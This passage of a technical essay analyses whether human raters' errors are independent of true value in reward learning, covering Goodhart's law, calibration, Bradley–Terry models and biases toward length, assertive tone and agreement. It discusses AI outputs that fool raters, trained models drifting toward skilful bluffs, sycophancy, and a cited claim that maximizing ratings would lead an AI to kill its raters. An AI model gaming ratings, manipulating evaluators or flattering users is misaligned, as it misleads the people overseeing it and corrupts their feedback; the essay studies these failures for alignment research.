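Kwa's reply answers the circularity objection, because the truth of a claim about how tricks work doesn't depend on what it implies about optimisation. The reply also supports the pessimistic theorem much better than the optimistic one. When errors are heavy-tailed, the result of strict selection depends mainly on the true value of hugely overrated answers, which is what Kwa's one-sided claim addresses. If their value is about average, selection gains almost nothing.

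The theorem for very light tails relies on the other half of independence, that good answers receive large positive errors as often as bad ones do. It needs this because high ratings in that case come from a good answer together with a fairly large error. Thomas suggested that the theorem's conclusion might still hold if the error is light-tailed at each true value V, provided V is well behaved. Kwa responded with a counterexample in which an unbiased, light-tailed error is zero for the most extreme answers and stops expected true value from growing without limit.

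### Elliptical distributions

As an alternative to independence, rotatingpaguro proposed that the joint density of error (X) and true value (V) might be proportional to e^(−(aX² + bV²)^c), which has ellipses as its lines of equal probability. With c = 1, X and V are normal and independent. With a smaller c, they have heavier tails and are still uncorrelated but not independent, because an answer with a huge error is also likely to have an unusually high or low true value.

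We can get such a distribution by giving each plan a random size S and writing V = S·A and X = S·B, where A and B are independent normal variables with mean zero. Among plans of the same size, V and X are normal and independent, so plans rated u are worth ku on average, with k = Var(A)/(Var(A) + Var(B)). Since k is the same for every size, this also holds across all plans. If B has four times the variance of A, a plan rated 100 is worth 20 on average, however heavy the tails are. If V were light-tailed and the errors were independent of it but had the same heavy tails as X, a plan rated 100 could be worth little more than average.

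Kwa thought an elliptical distribution could arise if every property of a plan contributed to both error and value, but found this less natural than independence, because properties that fool raters are probably specialised for doing so. Yet one of his and Thomas's examples of dependence fits an elliptical distribution well. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that more complicated or optimised plans probably have larger effects on the world, which increases the variance of V, and are harder to evaluate, which increases the variance of X. In the construction above, S has this same effect on both variances.

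For this kind of dependence to help, the spread of the error and the spread of value must grow in proportion to each other. If the spread of the error grows with the square of a plan's size while the spread of value grows only in proportion to size, k is smaller for larger plans, and large plans receive most of the extreme ratings. The post also mentions that the error might instead shrink as true value rises, because some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, such as a plan that comes with a formal proof a computer can check.

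### Errors that appear only in some domains

A reviewer, posting later under the same article, objects that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not if lifelike models of people far outnumbered actual people. Likewise, a clever expert can usually judge an ordinary safety plan well, but that judgment becomes unreliable if the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer does not expect such errors to behave at all like independent random noise.

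Such a failure can be very hard to detect before optimisation. Suppose that among ordinary answers, true value is standard normal and the rater's error is an independent normal variable with standard deviation 0.5. Suppose also that one answer in 10,000 is manipulative, gets a rating of 10 and is worth −5. Across all answers, the correlation between error and true value is only about −0.014. Answers rated above 3 are worth 2.5 on average, because fewer than 3% of them are manipulative. Among answers rated above 6, manipulative ones outnumber ordinary ones by about 2,500 to one, and the average value is almost exactly −5.

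The separate domain does harm here only because the manipulative answers in it have low value. If manipulation added 10 points to the rating and manipulative answers were as good as the rest, the error would be independent of true value. Kwa and the reviewer therefore disagree partly about what manipulative answers are like. Kwa expects the tricks to have little effect on true value, whereas the reviewer expects ratings in the new domain to be unrelated to true value or even to fall as true value rises.

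In a conversation with Eli Tyre, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the related claim that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation, and that an approximation causes no such problem if it is accurate everywhere. If the error never exceeds C in either direction, for example, the top-rated answer is worth at least its rating minus C. Its rating is at least the best answer's rating, which is at least the best answer's value minus C. The top-rated answer is therefore worth at most 2C less than the best one, whether or not error and value are independent.

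Tyre offered a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, so he switched to lighter books that were quicker to read. He thought page count had always been an imperfect measure of what he cared about, not that it had failed to generalise to some strange new domain, since light books are ordinary. His example fits the feature model better than Wentworth's description. Ease of reading raises the page count and probably lowers the value of each page, so the error depends on true value even among familiar books. But Tyre accepted that the dangerous cases are those where a model is very inaccurate in some region.

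The discussion began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky claims that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human ratings will therefore predict the errors too, including high scores for outputs that fool the raters. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

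Rating errors can be systematic, as Yudkowsky claims, and still be independent of true value. For example, raters might give an extra point to any answer with a table, when good and bad answers are equally likely to contain one. Refuting independence requires showing that true value helps to predict the error. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion, that maximising ratings would be lethal, does require dependence if the starting point is safe, because selecting for high ratings cannot lower expected true value below its starting level when the error is independent.

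A commenter on the conversation objected to treating a rating U as true value V plus error X. The formula U = V + X suggests that every rating contains some true value, when in a new domain the rating may have nothing to do with it. The commenter's example takes two arbitrary functions as U and V and calculates X as the difference. If U and V are independent with equal variances, the correlation between X and V is −0.71, and a high rating consists entirely of error. Kwa replied that this case is not typical, because a rating trained to approximate true value correlates with it through real features in the data, not by coincidence, although those features might be neither additive nor independent. His reply explains why ratings work on familiar answers, but it doesn't show that the same features will still carry information about true value in answers unlike any the rater has seen.

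### Why keep the assumption?

Thomas and Kwa list independence as one of two "really strong assumptions" in their post that real life violates. The other is that optimisation works like selecting outputs above a cut-off. In the discussion of Tyre and Wentworth's conversation, Kwa said that independence was probably the biggest weakness of his post with Thomas.

Kwa defended assuming independence by saying that earlier work had already shown that optimising for one goal can be bad for another. He and Thomas thought it more interesting that optimisation can fail even when the error is unrelated to true value, so they studied the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, although Kwa considers the extremal kind more important overall. This is a good reason to assume independence in the heavy-tailed theorem, where the assumption rules out the obvious explanation for failure, that raters favour bad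 answers. It doesn't justify the assumption in the light-tailed theorem, whose conclusion that true value grows without limit depends on raters being as generous to the best answers as to the worst.

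## Do calibrated raters and bounded rating scales allow independent error?

Kwa's argument for independence concerns what sways a rater, such as rhetoric or tone that has little to do with quality. But the way a rater turns an impression into a score can also make error depend on true value, even when nothing irrelevant sways the rater. A calibrated rater, for example, gives each answer a score equal to its expected true value given everything the rater has seen. Among the answers that such a rater scores at 7, the average true value is 7.

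### Raters who report a best estimate

Write the calibrated rater's score as U = E[V | evidence]. The part of true value that the rater misses, V − U, averages zero whatever the evidence, so it is uncorrelated with U. It follows that Cov(U, V) = Var(U), and therefore

Cov(X, V) = Cov(U, V) − Var(V) = Var(U) − Var(V).

The variance of V is the variance of the rater's estimates plus the average variance that remains once the rater has seen the evidence, so

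Cov(X, V) = −E[Var(V | evidence)].

A calibrated rater's error is negatively correlated with the true value V unless the evidence determines V completely. When the evidence is incomplete, a sensible estimate is often closer to the average than the true value is, so the rater tends to underrate the best answers and overrate the worst.

Suppose the true value V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rater forms an impression S = V + N, where N is independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. If the rater reports S, the error is N, which is independent of V. A calibrated rater reports S/2 instead, because half the variance of S is noise. The error is then (N − V)/2, which has a correlation of −0.71 with V. Both raters still rank any set of answers the same way, so a developer who keeps the top-rated answer would keep the same one with either rater.

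Whether the error is independent thus depends on the rating scale, but the result of selection doesn't. Selection keeps working as long as E[V | U = u], the expected true value given the rating, keeps rising with u. It does for both raters, since it equals u/2 for the first and u for the second.

For a calibrated rater E[V | U = u] is always u, so answers rated at least t are worth at least t on average, however heavy the tails of the noise. This may seem to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' theorem that selection achieves nothing in the limit when errors are heavy-tailed. But a calibrated rater doesn't give a very high rating to an answer whose impression only a freak error could explain. Suppose V is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and N follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Then

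E[V | S = s] = 2s / (s² + 2).

A rater who reports the best estimate of V gives a rating of 0.71 when the impression S is 1.4, 0.20 when it is 10, and 0.02 when it is 100. The top-rated answers then have an average true value of 0.71. If the rater reports S instead, the error is independent of V, and the average true value of the selected answers falls back to 0 as selection gets stricter. Here the two raters rank answers differently, and the one whose error depends on V is far more useful.

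Paying raters for accuracy encourages this kind of dependence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses the standard notion of a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty, such as squared error, that a forecaster minimises only by reporting the probability they believe. If a developer later checks some answers and fines raters by the squared gap between their score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), a rater who is 80% sure that an answer is correct does best to report 0.8.

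Unequal penalties change the scale of the rater's reports. If a logarithmic penalty weighs incorrect answers three times as heavily as correct ones, Gans's formula gives a best report of 0.57 for the same belief. That report is no longer calibrated, but it still rises with the rater's confidence, so the answers stay in the same order.

### Classical and Berkson error

The rater who reports S makes a classical error, and the calibrated rater makes a Berkson error. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that Berkson error typically arises when a study assigns one estimated exposure to a whole group of workers, whose true exposures vary around it. Something similar happens when a rater gives a 7 to every answer that looks fine at a glance.

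An error cannot be both classical and Berkson unless it is constant. If X is uncorrelated with both V and U, it is also uncorrelated with their difference, which is X itself, so its variance is zero. Ratings vary more than true value under classical error and less under Berkson error.

Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, study survey answers that are optimal predictions of the true value, and so contain Berkson error. Their working paper (2000) gives a reason to expect such answers in practice: people who know they don't know the true value may interpret "what is the value?" as "what is your best estimate?". An annotator asked to score a proof they only partly understand is in much the same position.

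Hyslop and Imbens also show that errors of this kind bias a regression towards zero when the predictions are the dependent variable. Fitting a reward model to human scores is such a regression. In the normal example, each extra point of true value raises the calibrated rater's average score by only half a point. This shrinkage doesn't harm the ranking if it is the same for every kind of quality. But if some qualities are easier to see than others, the reward model learns to give too little weight to the harder ones.

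### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, higher than the true value of the option it describes. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is all error because the true value is zero. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

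The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average and is the best option 73% of the time. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original article gave shortfalls of 0.22 and 0.05, but Smith and Winkler corrected these in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation.

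The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes one line. Let i be the option with the highest rating and j the one with the highest true value. Then

Uᵢ − Vᵢ ≥ Uᵢ − Vⱼ ≥ Uⱼ − Vⱼ.

The first step holds because Vⱼ is at least Vᵢ, and the second because Uᵢ is at least Uⱼ. If errors are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity averages at least zero. The argument holds even if the errors depend on true value or on one another.

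Errors that the options share cause less overrating, however. Suppose two answers are equally good, each rating has an error of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the higher-rated answer is chosen. If the errors are independent of each other, the chosen answer's error is +1 in 75% of cases and −1 in the other 25%, so it is overrated by 0.5 on average. If the rater is in a good or bad mood and makes the same error on both answers, the average overrating is zero.

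Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation and choosing the option with the highest result, which amounts to calibrating the estimates. The disappointment then disappears on average, because an option rated u is worth u on average whether or not it is chosen. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get the necessary probability distributions. A person who rates AI outputs can learn these distributions from seeing the base model's answers, but training then changes the answers.

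### Why calibration can fail after training

Selecting answers by rating alone preserves calibration. If a developer keeps or discards answers based only on U, the surviving answers rated 8 are a representative sample of all answers rated 8, so they are still worth 8 on average. The ideal policy under a KL penalty also preserves calibration, because it multiplies the probability of every answer rated 8 by the same factor.

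Real training can change the mix of answers that receive the same rating. Suppose that 90% of the base model's answers rated 8 are sound, with a true value of 8.5, and 10% are skilful bluffs, with a true value of 3.5. Their average true value is 8, so the rater is calibrated. If bluffing is easier to learn than sound reasoning, and bluffs grow to 60% of the answers rated 8, the average true value falls to 5.5. The rater sees the same kind of evidence as before, so still gives these answers an 8.

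A calibrated rater can also be too harsh on a model that has improved. Suppose training raises the average true value from 0 to 2 without changing the noise. The average rating from the rater who reports S/2 then rises only to 1. It would also rise to 1 if training made answers look 2 points better than they are without changing their true value. The rater's impressions have the same average and spread in both cases, so we can't tell from the ratings which has happened.

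Measurements with classical error transfer better between populations. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* describes an ideal radiation meter with classical error, which would suit a study of any population because its reading for one person doesn't depend on anyone else's dose. A rater who reports S is like that meter, as long as training doesn't change the noise. A rater who reports S/2 relies on an assumption about how good answers usually are, which becomes outdated as the model changes.

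### Scales with a top and a bottom

Most rating forms have a lowest and a highest score. Suppose ratings and true values both lie between 0 and 10, and the base model produces answers with true values at, or arbitrarily close to, both 0 and 10. If the error is independent of the true value, it must then be zero.

Suppose the error X exceeds some δ > 0 with positive probability. The true value V also exceeds 10 − δ with positive probability. If X and V are independent, both must sometimes happen for the same answer, and its rating would then exceed 10, which the scale doesn't allow. So X is never positive, and the same argument at the bottom of the scale shows that it is never negative.

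If true values cover only part of the scale, there is a little room for independent error. For true values from 2 to 9, such an error can raise a rating by at most 1 point or lower it by at most 2.

When true values span a 0-to-10 scale, error can be unbiased at every value only if raters make no mistakes about answers worth exactly 0 or 10. A perfect answer can't receive an 11 to balance an 8. In practice, the limits of the scale probably make error tend to fall as true value rises. Suppose true values are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, equally often, and a rater's impression is 2 points too high or too low with equal chance, but impressions below 0 or above 10 are recorded as 0 or 10. Answers worth 10 then get a 10 or an 8, for an average error of −1, and answers worth 0 have an average error of +1. The correlation between error and true value is −0.22, even though the error in the rater's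 impressions was independent of true value.

Putting ratings and true value on different scales avoids the problem in some cases. If the worst answers average 3 and the best average 7, true value can be measured on a scale from 3 to 7, which allows an independent error of up to 3 points either way. But if true value varies continuously, no choice of scale works for a single rating on a form with five options. The sum of a continuous variable and an independent error is continuous, so it can't take just five values, whatever numbers the developer assigns to them. An average over many raters can take more values, but it still can't fall outside the scale.

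### Thumbs up or thumbs down

The simplest rating scale has two options. Let V be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let U be 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. Let p be the share of good answers, α the chance that a bad answer gets a thumbs up, and β the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs down.

A bad answer can only be overrated, and its average error is α. A good answer can only be underrated, and its average error is −β. The covariance between a variable and one that takes only the values 0 and 1 is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages, so

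Cov(X, V) = −p(1 − p)(α + β).

If both kinds of answer occur, the covariance between the error and the true value is zero only when the rater makes no mistakes. With p = 0.7, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the covariance is −0.063 and the correlation is −0.38. Relabelling the two ratings doesn't make the error independent, because adding an error that varies independently to a true value of 0 or 1 produces at least three different totals, and the scale has only two ratings.

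The ratings are still useful, since 91% of the answers with a thumbs up are good, compared with 70% of all answers. But 91% is the most that selecting answers by a single rating can achieve, because no rating is higher than a thumbs up. Training can do better or much worse, depending on which approved answers it makes more common. A model that gives only bad answers that fool the rater gets the same perfect approval rate as a model that gives only good answers.

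### Comparing two answers

When annotators pick the better of two answers, developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the picks. This model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))).

A gap of 1 between the scores means that a wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The formula is equivalent to assuming that a rater's impression of each answer is its score plus independent noise. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−e^(−x)), and the rater picks the answer with the higher impression. For a to win with an impression of x, b's impression must be below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second and adding up over all x gives

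∫ e^(r(a) − x) · exp(−e^(−x)(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b)))) dx,

and substituting w = e^(−x) turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, treat it as one member of a family in which each item has a fixed utility and the noise is independent and identically distributed. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 is the member with normal noise.

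Bradley–Terry therefore looks like the independent-error model, but its noise is only random rating noise. The score r stands for T, the average judgement, so more data doesn't reduce systematic error. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer with an invented citation to a plain and correct one. The fitted gap in favour of the answer with the invented citation is ln(7/3), or 0.85, and its standard error falls from about 0.22 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000.

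The shape of the noise matters only if a developer acts on a rater's single picks. The Gumbel distribution's upper tail is exponential, so the cap on selection under exponential errors applies. If r is standard normal in the base distribution, the average r of a rater's favourite among n answers approaches 1 as n grows. A developer who first fits r to many comparisons and then selects on the fitted values doesn't face this limit.

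### Raters with different hidden contexts

The errors that remain after averaging can come from facts about the raters that are missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such facts hidden context, such as who the rater is, which criterion they were told to apply, and what mood they were in. The paper defines u(a, z) as the utility of answer a in context z, and examines whether a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average utility over contexts.

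It does if the deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition also holds. This requirement is stricter than independence between error and true value, which allows the spread of the errors to differ between answers as long as the spread is unrelated to how good the answers are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others, assuming unlimited comparisons between uniformly chosen pairs. Borda count measures how often an answer wins but not by how much. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while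 the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the model learns to leave it out.

No method can recover the average from these votes. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would leave users 0.4 points worse off on average, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the ranking can be wrong even when a majority prefers the better answer in every pair.

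A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. Options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 is always worth a, while an option of 0.8 or more is worth either 2a or nothing, with equal chance, so the average utility is a for both kinds. But the Borda count is a + 0.1 for the safe options and a/2 + 0.05 for the risky ones. The best option, a = 1, has a count of 0.55 and so ranks below every safe option above 0.45. The scores they fitted followed the Borda count closely.

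Siththaranjan and colleagues also found hidden context in real human feedback. In one of Anthropic's public datasets, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't show which criterion they used. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets. They then fitted models that estimate both the average and the spread of each answer's utility. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variance in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

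Developers rarely compare uniformly chosen pairs. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, and the learned order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. It studied models that predict the outcomes of events, not human ratings, but it suggests that a reward model's ranking can depend on which answers the developer chose to compare.

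Sometimes the raters as a group have no consistent ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but by two votes to one the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a cycle. Bradley–Terry would give all three answers the same score. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, developers can't identify the mix of preferences behind pairwise choices without rankings of three or more answers.

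### Does Bradley–Terry fit human votes?

Researchers can test the Bradley–Terry noise assumption without knowing the true value of any answer. But because the test doesn't use true values, it can't detect systematic error. If every rater overrates long answers by the same amount, the votes can still fit the model perfectly.

Makur and Singh tested votes from the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare the responses of two chatbots. They fitted scores to half of the votes and checked how well these predicted the other half, repeating the test with different random splits. About 10% of the splits showed a significant misfit for small groups of chatbots, compared with about 60% for the 21 most frequently compared chatbots. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) used a different test, which checks whether adding features to the Bradley–Terry model improves its fit by more than chance would. It rejected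 Bradley–Terry on all eight real-world datasets, including votes on language models.

These results are weaker evidence about individual answers than they may appear. Each item in the LMSYS test is a chatbot, and its score covers every prompt that users tried. One chatbot might be better at code and another at poetry, which could make the model fit poorly even if raters judged each pair of answers exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Makur and Singh also kept track of which response came first, so a habit of favouring the first response would count as a misfit. And with enough votes, a test can reject a model for departures too small to matter.

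A more general test assumes only that impressions are fixed scores plus independent noise from a single distribution, whatever its shape. Under that assumption, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this condition to choices made by language models, for example between outcomes of moral dilemmas. Every model violated the condition significantly on every dataset, so no single ranking with such noise could explain the choices. This result concerns AI judges, which some developers use in place of human raters, but the same test could be applied to human votes on individual answers.

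## Which features raise human ratings without adding value?

The Bradley–Terry model can fit votes perfectly even when every rater makes the same mistake. To find such mistakes, researchers change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and try to keep its quality the same. If the quality does stay the same, any rise in ratings is error.

This kind of experiment supplies only half of what we need to know about independence. Let F measure how much of the feature an answer has, and let b be the number of rating points that each unit of F adds beyond what it is worth. For a rater who adds a point to any answer with a table, F is 1 or 0 and b is 1. If nothing else contributes to the error, then X = bF and

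Cov(X, V) = b · Cov(F, V).

The experiment estimates b. The covariance between F and V depends on whether the base model's better answers have more of the feature than its worse ones, which few studies measure. If F is unrelated to true value, the habit adds an independent error, as in the feature model. Otherwise it favours either good or bad answers, depending on which have more of the feature. The formula also assumes that b is the same for good and bad answers, which is false for some of the features below.

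### Length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected judgements of 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked specific errors, such as repetition or false claims. Longer texts scored higher, up to the point where they became repetitive.

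We can't determine b from this comparison, because the researchers did not vary length while holding content fixed. A longer how-to guide often contains more useful steps, so it may deserve its higher score.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, varied length directly by having a language model pad or trim existing answers without changing the content. In one example, padding lengthens an answer from 28 words to 44. Graduate students in computer science compared 250 edited answers with the originals on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally good. Three students rated each pair, and the average rating for overall quality was 2.94.

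This suggests that mild padding does little to raise ratings from a careful reader who can see both versions. But Xu and colleagues do not say how many of the 250 answers were padded and how many were trimmed. If the sample included both, a preference for longer answers would partly cancel out.

If raters give length more credit than it deserves, their error probably rises with true value among short answers, because the longer ones tend to be more complete. Among answers that are already complete, extra length is more likely to be repetition, so the error could fall as true value rises.

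### Assertive and persuasive tone

Hosking and colleagues tested tone with a second set of 1,500 answers from five models. A hidden instruction told the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, for some answers, and told the same model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors they found. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the table leaves refusals out.

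| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in cautious answers. They reported about a fifth as many in answers written without a tone instruction, and less than a tenth as many in assertive answers.

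The percentages in the right-hand column are based on few answers. They match 6 mistaken answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. So the experiment doesn't establish that assertive answers are less accurate. But nothing in these figures suggests that telling a model to sound knowledgeable made it more accurate, even though doing so halved the errors that crowdworkers reported.

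A tone that hides mistakes matters for independence because it raises the ratings only of answers that contain mistakes. Suppose a factual mistake takes 2 points off an answer's true value, and a rater who notices it takes 2 points off the rating. If we treat the ratio of the two columns as the chance of noticing, mistaken answers are overrated by 0.9 points on average when they sound cautious and by 1.8 when they sound assertive. Accurate answers get the right rating in either tone. The error is therefore higher for worse answers, even if tone is unrelated to accuracy. Raters would miss some mistakes in either tone, but the assertive tone doubles the average error on mistaken answers.

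Complex language had a different effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate when the instruction asked for simple words (5.1%) as when it asked for technical ones (4.4%), but the researchers found mistakes in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. Complex answers also received slightly higher quality scores. If the difference in accuracy is real, raters' preference for complex language favours better answers and so correlates positively with true value. But that difference is based on only about 15 simple answers with mistakes and 11 complex ones.

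A persuasive style can also win comparisons. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to a wordy, chatty style. The two percentages don't show how often people chose a wrong answer over a right one, since most of the preferred answers could have been correct.

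### Agreement with the rater

Sycophancy is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked whether human raters favored sycophantic answers in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these labels.

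The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, or about 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

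A gap of 0.24 hardly matters in a single comparison, but if it is a systematic error, more comparisons won't remove it. The regression can't prove that agreement caused the choices, because answers that match a user's views may also differ from other answers in ways the 23 labels don't cover.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested causation with two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose conflicts in which the forum had judged the user in the wrong. Each participant read either an AI response that affirmed the user's actions or one that agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic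 or not.

Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9% higher in both experiments, an estimated 0.64 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. It made them more certain that they (or the user in the story) were in the right, by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. It also made them less willing to apologise or make amends.

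If the forum's verdict is the standard for true value, the worse response in the first experiment received the higher rating, so error and value are negatively correlated across those responses. Someone who thinks such conversations are meant to comfort could reject that standard. The effect also appeared when participants judged a stranger's conflict, which makes it more relevant to paid annotators, who mostly read about other people's problems.

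The negative link depends partly on which conflicts the researchers chose. When the user is in the right, the affirming response is also the correct one, so any extra rating for agreement goes to the better answer. In a mixed set of questions, whether the link is positive or negative depends on how often users are right and how often a wrong answer repeats the user's mistake.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. The objection applies to most of Sharma and colleagues' tests, which measure how assistants respond to a user's stated views. Those tests show that models are sycophantic, but they are weaker evidence about raters than the choices and ratings above.

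### Expectations about the product

People may also rate a system partly on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues assigned each of 162 participants to one of six GPT and Claude models. Participants first saw a page that accurately described either their model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. They then used their assigned model to produce an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

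Before typing anything, participants who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though the participants who expected too much had used weaker models on average. Their models were weaker because no one could expect a stronger model than the best in a family, or a weaker one than the worst.

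The model's actual capability affected the quality of what participants produced, but the description had no detectable effect on it. Participants' impressions changed depending on whether the model had met their expectations and how capable they felt while using it. The quality of their work did not predict those changes (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, neither significant).

That last result may understate how much quality matters. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. A noisy measure of quality makes any real link between quality and impressions look weaker.

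Whether the error from a model's reputation is independent of true value depends on which outputs we compare. If a rater sees answers from only one model, its reputation adds roughly the same amount to every rating, and a constant error is independent of true value. Across several named models, the stronger ones usually have better reputations, so the error is higher for better answers. In the experiment, the error was negatively correlated with true value by design, because the weaker models got the overstated descriptions.

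Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure how well developers manage expectations. Their experiment supports this less directly than they suggest. Participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, while users of Chatbot Arena vote before they see the models' names. Participants also rated a whole session with one model, whereas annotators in RLHF usually judge single answers. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much hiding the names helps if users can recognise a model by its style.

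### One impression that colours the rest

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression or one conspicuous quality influences a rater's judgement of other qualities. Hosking and colleagues tested for it by showing crowdworkers some answers next to the wrong prompts. A recipe shown as the answer to a question about tax is irrelevant, but it contains no more factual errors than it would next to the right prompt. The researchers told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched answers as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

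This form of the halo effect makes bad answers look worse than they are. A mismatched answer rightly loses points for irrelevance, but it also loses points for errors it doesn't contain. Because raters underrate worse answers in this way, the rating error is positively correlated with true value. If raters exaggerated every difference in quality by the same proportion, scaling the ratings down would remove this correlation.

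When one visible quality raises ratings of other qualities, the error is harder to correct. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymous models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and grounding in evidence. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not fully explain the shift.

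To see what such a halo does to the error, suppose true value is fluency plus accuracy, V = f₁ + f₂. The rater judges fluency correctly but lets it supply a share h of the score for accuracy. Then

U = f₁ + h·f₁ + (1 − h)·f₂,

so the error is X = h(f₁ − f₂), and

Cov(X, V) = h · (Var(f₁) − Var(f₂)).

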